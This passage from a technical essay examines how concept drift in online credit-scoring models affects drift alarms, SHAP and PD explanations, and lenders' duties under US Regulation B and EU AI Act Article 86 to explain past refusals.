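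Larger drifts can be harder to detect, because the forest recovers from them faster. $S_t$ peaked at about 33 on average for drifts that raised the error rate by 19 to 25 points, but at only 19 for drifts that raised it by 50 points. With a threshold of 25, the monitor caught 92% of the drifts that raised the error rate by about 33 points and 4% of those that raised it by 50. A threshold of 8 caught nearly every drift above 15 points, but it causes too many false alarms when the data are noisy.

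Minato and colleagues then replayed the streams with parts of the forest's learning switched off. Ordinary leaf updates accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors, and the first tree replacement for only 0.7%. But replacing trees made the monitor miss more drifts in this test. With a drift of 33 points and a threshold of 50, it detected 49 of 100 drifts when no tree could be replaced, 18 when only the first replacement could happen, and none when the forest worked normally.

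An error alarm is a poor trigger for recomputing an online model's effect curve, because the updates that remove the errors can also change the curve. A forest that adapts quickly can therefore end up with an outdated explanation and no alarm. A frozen model's errors persist after real drift and set off the alarm, but if the mix of applicants hasn't changed, recomputing the PD curve gives the same curve as before.

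The number of drifts found depends heavily on the detector. On 1,080 simulated series of financial returns, the Page-Hinkley test, which also accumulates errors, found 932 drifts when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree and none when it monitored the forest. ADWIN found 1,063 with the forest because it compares the averages of two windows and doesn't need a long run of errors. However, the stream-learning library River runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 observations by default. An external ADWIN with that setting missed more than half of the synthetic drifts above 35 points when the forest's own detectors checked at every observation.

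The forest can also cause false alarms. On a stream of flying-insect sensor readings that contains one known gradual drift, the Page-Hinkley test raised 7 alarms with a single tree and 86 with the forest. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to the forest replacing old trees with new ones that have not yet learned enough, which causes bursts of errors. ADWIN also scored poorly on this stream.

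The Page-Hinkley alarms returned when the test was run on a forest that doesn't adapt, and it found 913 of the 1,080 drifts. But after the most severe synthetic drift, that forest's accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive one's. Few lenders would accept such a loss of accuracy just to learn when an explanation has changed. A lender could instead recompute the explanation whenever the adaptive forest replaces a tree, since the software counts replacements. But in these trials that forest replaced a tree about once every 170 observations even without a drift, so recomputing at each replacement would be much like recomputing on a schedule.

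### Alarms on attributions

An alarm can also monitor the explanations themselves, without labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before a model's predictions reach users from monitoring afterwards, when the true outcomes may become known.

The detector that Mougan and colleagues propose is a classifier that tries to tell old SHAP values from new ones. It works in four steps:

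1. Compute SHAP values for data from the training period that the model didn't train on.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new data with the same model.
3. Train a classifier on part of the combined SHAP values to predict which are old and which are new.
4. Measure its AUC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart, and a clearly higher one sets off the alarm.

In their trials this classifier is a logistic regression, so its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed.

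Mougan and colleagues tested a shift that changes only the correlation between two features. They drew 50,000 observations of two uncorrelated standard normal features as the old data, and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2 as the new data. They trained boosted trees to predict the product of the two features, then compared the old and new distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test detected no change in either input taken alone (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but it did detect a change in the SHAP values of both features (both p-values below $10^{-147}$).

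Calculating SHAP values for a perfect model shows where the signal comes from. If $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the reference data are the uncorrelated observations, each feature has a SHAP value of $x_1 x_2/2$. Its mean is 0 in the old data and 0.1 in the new data, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 50,000 observations on each side, the gap between the means is about 32 standard errors. With 1,200 on each side, a month of the lender's applicants, the gap would still be nearly 5 standard errors.

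In this example, both SHAP values are exactly half the prediction, so a test on the predictions would find the same change. Mougan and colleagues also report that a classifier trained on the predictions detects shifts of this kind. Unlike the predictions, the SHAP values help to locate the cause. When the target also included a third feature that hadn't changed, the detector's coefficient for that feature was close to zero.

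Monitoring SHAP values also avoids some needless alarms. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no influence on the target, a test on the inputs detected the change, but tests on the SHAP values and predictions did not.

However, logistic regression can miss some changes in the SHAP values. In the earlier example, where $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, both the old and the new SHAP values are spread symmetrically around zero. Any weighted sum of them is too, so the AUC stays at 0.5. A more flexible classifier could find the change, because the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to have the same sign once the correlation has risen.

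Using real data from the US census, Mougan and colleagues trained models on Californians in 2014 and compared the Californians' SHAP values with those for people in other places in 2018. For a model that predicted whether someone's commute took more than 20 minutes, the detector found the largest difference in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. For an employment model, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. For an income model, Kansas differed most, and place of birth, race and working hours were among the main features behind the difference.

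These results show that the detector can find differences and name features, but they provide little evidence about drift over time, because most of the comparisons change the place as well as the year. The comparison of California in 2014 and 2018 changes only the year, and it gave the smallest difference for commuting and income.

Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect real drift. SHAP values don't depend on the labels, so if the model is frozen, the reference data are fixed and $P(X)$ hasn't changed, their distribution is the same before and after the drift. No classifier can then distinguish the SHAP values from before and after the drift better than chance. The lender therefore can't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that its explanations still describe its borrowers.

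An attribution alarm also mainly saves the analyst's time rather than computation, because it has to compute SHAP values for the new data before it can compare them. The same is true of running ADWIN on iPDP curves, as in the electricity trial.

### Rankings that stay the same under drift

A simpler attribution alarm checks only whether the most important features have changed. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) combines this check with three others and recommends an audit if any of the four detects a problem. The first of the other checks trains a domain classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The second estimates the model's performance from its predicted probabilities. The third fits one decision tree to the model's predictions on old data and another to its predictions on new data, then compares the two trees' top features.

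Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on five data sets, added noise to the test inputs, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. On a survey of consumer spending, normally distributed noise left the forest's AUC at 87% and its top five features in the same order. But the domain classifier reported drift, and the two imitation trees shared only two of their top five features.

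Despite that disagreement, the unchanged SHAP ranking may have been correct, since the noise hardly affected the model's performance. A result on synthetic data is more worrying, because the forest's AUC fell from 94.7% to 84.6% while its top five features stayed in the same order. A ranking also doesn't show changes in size. If every feature's average SHAP value doubled, the order would be the same.

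After the researchers altered age and race in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, the false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model flagged as likely to) rose from 37.8% to 70.4% for the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% for the other group. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points for each. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change. An auditor who checked only the SHAP ranking would have missed this serious harm, and no SHAP ranking could have measured it, because false positive rates depend on labels.

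Zafar and colleagues added the noise to the inputs and left the outcomes unchanged. They describe this as covariate drift, but it also made the recorded features less predictive of the outcomes. This changes $P(Y \mid X)$, and a frozen model's attributions can't reflect that change.

The study includes one natural drift, from spending in 2017–2019 to spending in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The top five features kept their order in the forest, but a new feature replaced one of the top five in the boosted trees.

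The combined system recommended an audit in every run, but every run contained drift, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for false alarms. The comparison of imitation trees seems especially likely to produce false alarms. Its overlap score is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so replacing one feature out of five lowers it to 4/6, or 67%, which is below a 70% threshold that Zafar and colleagues discuss. Decision trees can easily change that much when refitted to another sample from the same distribution.

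### A local alarm that needs no attributions

If the lender keeps a SHAP explanation for every customer, an alarm for the whole model is too crude, because an update may affect only a few of them. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, present a method called CDLEEDS that looks for the customers whose explanations have probably changed. It starts from the rule that attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline:

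$$\sum_j \phi_{t,j}(x) = f_t(x) - \phi_{t,0}$$

Here $\phi_{t,j}(x)$ is the attribution of feature $j$ at time $t$, and $\phi_{t,0}$ is the baseline. If the right-hand side changes between two times, at least one attribution must change too. Applicant B has a predicted risk of 25% and a baseline of 17%, so the attributions add up to 8 points. If B's predicted risk is 31% after an update and the baseline is 18%, they must add up to 13 points. The lender can then tell that B's old explanation is wrong without computing new SHAP values.

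Checking every customer after every update would still require a lot of predictions, and a single prediction can fluctuate. CDLEEDS therefore compares averages over similar people. With $N(x)$ for the times at which observations similar to $x$ arrived, it tests whether

$$E_{u \in N(x),\, u < t}\left[f_u(x_u) - \phi_{u,0}\right] \neq E_{v \in N(x),\, v \geq t}\left[f_v(x_v) - \phi_{v,0}\right]$$

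A tree of clusters sorts the observations into groups, and each group keeps the differences between prediction and baseline for up to 200 recent observations. A t-test compares the older half of these differences with the newer half. If the halves differ at the 1% level, the lender recomputes the explanations of the customers in that group. The method uses the prediction the model made when each observation arrived, so it doesn't have to rerun the model on old observations. It also removes groups that stop receiving observations.

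Suppose the differences within a group have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 observations in each half, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the averages must differ by about 1.8 points to set off the alarm.

The monitored difference equals the sum of the SHAP values only if both use the same baseline. CDLEEDS uses the model's prediction for a running average of past inputs, which can differ from the model's average prediction. The lender's four sample applicants have an average income of 48.75 and an average debt of 10. The model predicts a risk of 15.3% for those averages, but its average prediction for the four applicants is 17%.

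### The trials of CDLEEDS

Haug and colleagues trained an online logistic regression on four data sets and tracked the SHAP values of 100 observations in each. They recomputed an observation's values only when its group raised an alarm or when the observation moved to a new group. The table compares this with recomputing at every time step. The third column, which is not from the paper, gives the fixed interval that would have required the same number of recomputations.

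| Data set | Fewer recalculations | Equivalent schedule | Average deviation from the true SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 80.05% | Every 5 steps | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | 95.71% | Every 23 steps | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (IQ tests) | 95.97% | Every 25 steps | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 56.11% | Every 2.3 steps | 0.11 |

The savings are large compared with recomputing at every step, but Haug and colleagues didn't test the method against a fixed schedule. On the electricity data, recomputing at every second step would have saved 50%, and no explanation would have been more than one step old. The trial therefore doesn't show that recomputing when an alarm fires works better than recomputing at regular intervals.

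Haug and colleagues call the deviations negligible because some attributions were as large as 17.5 or −24. This compares an average error with the most extreme values, which makes the error look small. Attributions of that size must be in log-odds, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. On that scale, an error of 0.45 in one feature's attribution changes its effect on the odds by a factor of about 1.6, which could matter to a customer near the cutoff.

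CDLEEDS also combines the group tests into one alarm for the whole stream, and in this form it was compared with six other detectors on 11 data sets. Each detector's score was the average of the share of known drifts it found and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS averaged 0.58, ADWIN 0.56 and DDM 0.44. A detector that raised an alarm at every step would find every drift and score at least 0.5, so even the best of these results is modest.

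### Attributions that change while their sum does not

A change in the sum means that an attribution has changed, but attributions can also change while the sum stays the same. Suppose a customer's attributions are +2 for debt and −1 for income, and an update changes them to −1 and +2. The sum is +1 both times, so CDLEEDS doesn't detect the change, even though the main reason for the customer's high risk has shifted from debt to income.

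A linear model can produce this change. Suppose both features have a mean of zero and the customer's values are 2 and −1. The model $x_1 + x_2$ gives the first pair of attributions, and the model $-0.5x_1 - 2x_2$ gives the second. The sum does change for most other customers. For someone with the values 3 and 0, it goes from +3 to −1.5. The lender would therefore learn from other groups' alarms that the model had changed, and could then recompute everyone's explanations.

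An explanation can change without any group raising an alarm. Suppose the lender records income twice, from payslips and from bank statements, and the two figures always agree. If an update moves all the weight from one column to the other, the credit for income moves with it, but every prediction and every error stays the same. Neither CDLEEDS nor an error alarm can detect this change. An alarm that computes SHAP values with the updated model, filling in missing features without regard to the others, would detect it.

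### Explaining the changed model or the drift itself

Muschalik and colleagues suggest that after an alarm the lender explain what changed in the model, rather than publish a new explanation next to the old one, so that users can build on what they already know. They compare the current model $h_t$ with a reference model $h_r$, such as the last one the lender explained, and report how each feature's permutation importance has changed. Two settings control how sensitive the method is, and so how often users get a new explanation.

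To measure how much the model has changed, they discuss the expected discrepancy, the average difference between the two models' predictions:

$$\Delta(h_r, h_t) = \int \lVert h_t(x) - h_r(x) \rVert\, p(x)\, dx$$

Suppose the lender's coefficient falls from 50 to 25. The predicted risks of the four sample applicants then fall by 5, 10, 5 and 4 points, so the expected discrepancy is 6 points. This measure ignores changes that affect only a model's internal structure. An update can rearrange all of a decision tree's splits without changing the function the tree computes, and then nothing needs explaining. But the measure is also zero in the example with two income columns, because it averages over inputs that actually occur. The change in permutation importance would reveal the switch.

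In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) explain the drift rather than the model. They label each observation as coming from before or after the drift, train a classifier to predict that label, and explain the classifier with any standard method, such as permutation importance or counterfactuals. Where the classifier predicts no better than a guess based on the overall share of old and new observations, the data haven't drifted.

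In the earlier example of virtual drift, the number of low-debt applicants falls from 1,000 to 600 and the number of high-debt applicants rises from 200 to 600. With equal numbers of applicants from before and after the drift, a perfect classifier would assign a 37.5% chance of being new to a low-debt applicant and a 75% chance to a high-debt applicant. An explanation of the classifier would therefore identify debt as the feature that distinguishes new applicants from old ones.

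In the example of real drift, the same people apply, but the default rate of high-debt borrowers rises from 25% to 40%. The application data alone give every applicant a 50% chance of being new, so the method detects no change. If the lender adds the outcome as another column, the chance of being new becomes 62% for high-debt defaulters and 44% for high-debt repayers, and stays at 50% for everyone with low debt. This locates the change among high-debt borrowers, but the lender can only do it once the labels have arrived.

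This approach requires a known time of change, so a drift detector has to find one first. Hinder and colleagues also describe a version that does not need the time of change and divides the data into regions whose observations follow the same pattern over time.

An explanation of the drift and an explanation of the model change can differ without either being wrong. If applicants' ages change but the lender's frozen model ignores age, the explanation of the drift would include age, and the explanation of the model change would be empty. An online model that is still learning from a stable stream changes even though there is no drift to explain. Only a comparison that includes the lender's model can show whether that model's feature effects need recomputing.

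## Explaining a past decision, the current model or the world

Suppose the lender refuses applicant B in March and updates its model in June, and B writes in July to ask for the reasons. B earns 25,000 and owes 10,000. The March model, 5 + 50 × debt / income, gave B a risk of 25%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The June update cut the coefficient on debt / income from 50 to 25.

B may want to know why the lender refused, which depends on March's model. B may want to know how to get a loan next time, which depends on the model the lender uses then. Or B may want to know what would make a default less likely, which is a question about the world.

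If the lender computes SHAP values in July with June's model, it gets a risk of 15% for B. With the four sample applicants as reference data, the baseline is 11%, income adds 3.25 points and debt adds 0.75. These numbers describe June's model correctly, but they don't explain the lender's decision, because June's model would have approved the loan and the lender did not.

March's model is just as unsuitable for advice. Under that model, B would have to cut the debt to 7,500, but under June's model B only has to apply again. Even June's model is suitable only if B applies before the next update.

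Attributions can be a poor guide to action even when the model stays the same. In March, debt contributed only 1.5 of the 8 points that separated B from the baseline. B already owed the average amount, so bringing the debt to the average would have changed nothing, but owing 2,500 less would have got B the loan.

### What the lender has to keep

A saved copy of March's model isn't enough to reproduce March's explanation. In a linear model, for example, a feature's SHAP value depends on its coefficient, its value in B's application and its mean in the reference data. The saved model contains the coefficient, but neither it nor the application contains the mean.

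The lender's own model isn't linear, but it has the same problem. Suppose the lender kept the model and B's application but deleted the reference data, and in July replaced it with data from recent applicants, who have the same incomes as the original four but twice the debt.

| March's model, applicant B | With March's reference data | With July's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17% | 29% |
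| Income | +6.5 points | +10.5 points |
| Debt | +1.5 points | −14.5 points |
| Predicted risk | 25% | 25% |

Debt has changed from a small reason for the refusal to a large point in B's favour. The lender could easily miss this and believe it had reproduced the explanation, because the predicted risk matches the one on file.

Each question needs different records:

| Question | Model | Applicant's data | Other records |
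|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse B? | March's version and cutoff | The values the model used in March | March's reference data, and the explanation B received with its date and method |
| What would get B a loan? | The version that will judge the next application, and its cutoff | B's current values | The date of the advice and of the next planned update |
| How does the model treat applicants now? | The current version | None | Recent applicants as reference data, and the date |
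| What would make B less likely to default? | Possibly none | B's current values | Outcomes of past loans and evidence about causes |

The lender should keep the values from March even if they were wrong. If B really owed 6,000, the correct risk was 17% and the lender should have approved the loan. An explanation that uses the corrected debt would hide the mistake.

An online model can have too many versions to store. The lender could save a copy periodically, log every later update in order, and replay the log up to the day of the decision. For an adaptive random forest, it would also need the random numbers the algorithm drew for each tree. It is simpler to compute the explanation at the time of the decision and store it, but nobody can check a stored explanation without the model and the reference data.

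Storing the result matters even more for a running average such as iPDP, because no single saved version of the model can regenerate its curve.

### True to the model or true to the data

The SHAP values above were computed by filling in missing features regardless of the available ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call this the interventional approach in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). The observational approach fills them in conditional on the available ones. Chen and colleagues recount that Janzing and others (2019) and Sundararajan and Najmi objected to the observational approach because it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Frye and others objected to the interventional approach because it runs the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and others argued in 2020 that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as explanations.

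Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs the interventional approach, because the explanation has to be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one particular model and needs an explanation that is true to the data, which calls for the observational approach.

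They tested the loan case with a logistic regression on Lending Club data. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set them to their means one by one in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value, so no other order can lower them faster.

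The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to the dropped ones. They also found that Elastic Net regression spreads weight among correlated genes by itself, so a biologist could change the model instead of the explanation.

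Drift in the correlations between features can make an observational explanation out of date while leaving an interventional one unchanged. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with standard normal features and explain an input whose features all equal 1. If the features are independent, both approaches give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If the correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ then rises to 0.8 and the model stays frozen, the interventional credits don't change, but the observational ones become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. A lender that used the observational approach would therefore have to keep a record of the feature correlations in March as well as the averages.

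"True to the data" is also a slightly misleading name, because "data" here means only the features. With a frozen model, neither approach responds to a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone. The observational ranking helped in the gene experiment partly because the model was newly fitted. After real drift, rankings from a frozen model would still lead the biologist to the old genes.

The disagreement has continued. Mougan Navarro considers interventional values useful for sparse models and observational values better suited to highly correlated inputs. This rule depends on the model and the data rather than the purpose of the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and computes its fairness audit both ways.

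*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the right way to fill in a missing feature depends on why the features are correlated. The causal values equal the interventional ones if a common cause links the features, and the observational ones if the features influence each other.

When one feature causes the other, the causal values can differ from both of the other kinds. Suppose low income leads people into debt. If a linear model uses only debt, the causal version gives income some of the credit, because a change in income would change debt. If the model uses only income, the causal version gives debt no credit, while the observational approach would give it some. But the lender has to supply the causal assumptions and can't confirm them from a stream of applications.

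### Why a fresh curve is still not a causal effect

Recomputing a PD curve with the current model and reference data brings it up to date, but doesn't justify reading it causally. The lender's data probably don't meet the conditions for a causal reading, because illness can both lower income and cause defaults.

Suppose a raise has no effect on whether someone defaults. Ill people default 40% of the time and healthy people 10%, whatever they earn. Half of low earners are ill, but only a tenth of high earners are. Low earners then default 25% of the time and high earners 13%, so an accurate model's income curve falls by 12 points from low to high earners.

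Now suppose the government introduces generous sick pay, so that ill people keep their incomes. If a fifth of each income group is now ill, both groups default 16% of the time and the updated curve is flat. A raise never had any effect on default, but the lender might conclude from the two curves, both accurate, that income used to protect people and no longer does. More data from before the change would only have made the first curve more precise.

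To learn what a raise or a smaller debt would do, the lender needs an experiment or records that include the common causes. The lender can't learn this from B's own case, because B never got the loan and there is no outcome to observe.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons must be specific, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored".

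This wording suggests that B's explanation should come from March's model. It also seems to rule out observational SHAP values whenever they attribute part of the decision to a factor that the system didn't score. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against B, and the CFPB considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help.

The lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify B. If the notice leaves out the reasons, B has 60 days to request them and the lender has another 30 to reply. The lender could therefore update the model after refusing B but before the reasons are due. If the lender refused B in March and B first asked for the reasons in July, the request would probably be too late.

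The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other the average for those who barely passed. For a linear score, either method amounts to ranking interventional SHAP values, with the chosen group as the reference data.

The lender may calculate these averages "during the development or use of the system". Under virtual drift, the average from development can differ from the average from use, so debt can be a principal reason for refusal by the first but not by the second. The commentary doesn't settle which average to use in that case.

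The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders, for 25 months after notifying a consumer, to keep the application, other recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons. For decisions made entirely by computer, the commentary allows a lender to keep only the application data it entered into the system. Neither the rule nor the commentary mentions the model version or the reference data, so an examiner might find B's inputs and reasons on file but be unable to check that the inputs led to those reasons.

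A lender with a computerized system also doesn't have to keep a paper copy of the refusal notice if it can regenerate the information. June's model might produce a different notice, so a lender that relies on this option needs to keep March's model and averages, even though the rule doesn't list them.

The CFPB also issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, it barred lenders from excusing a missing or vague reason by saying their technology was too opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations, as the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), points out, so lenders must still give the actual reasons.

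### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, text as amended in July 2026). The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The last phrase also suggests that the explanation should cover March's decision rather than June's model.

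Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the leading case, C-203/22, in which a company refused a woman a phone contract after an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the "actual" profiling result. An explanation of a result recomputed with a later model would hardly meet that requirement.

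The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, which *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) also gave before the amendment. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 has a right whose scope depends on rules that don't apply yet.

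Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". (Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) If a lender retrains such a system every quarter, whether the Act applies depends largely on whether new coefficients count as a significant change in design. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital settles this.

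None of these American or European provisions on reasons and explanations addresses a model that changes after the decision. Official guidance on Article 86 may not come soon. The amended list of guidelines that the European Commission must write includes Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still lists the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk as a draft.

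BEUC has asked for guidelines on Article 86, although its requests don't mention updated models either. Its request that companies explain significant automated decisions without waiting to be asked would still help. If the lender had to send B an explanation with the refusal, it would compute the explanation in March, while the model and the reference data behind the decision were still in use.
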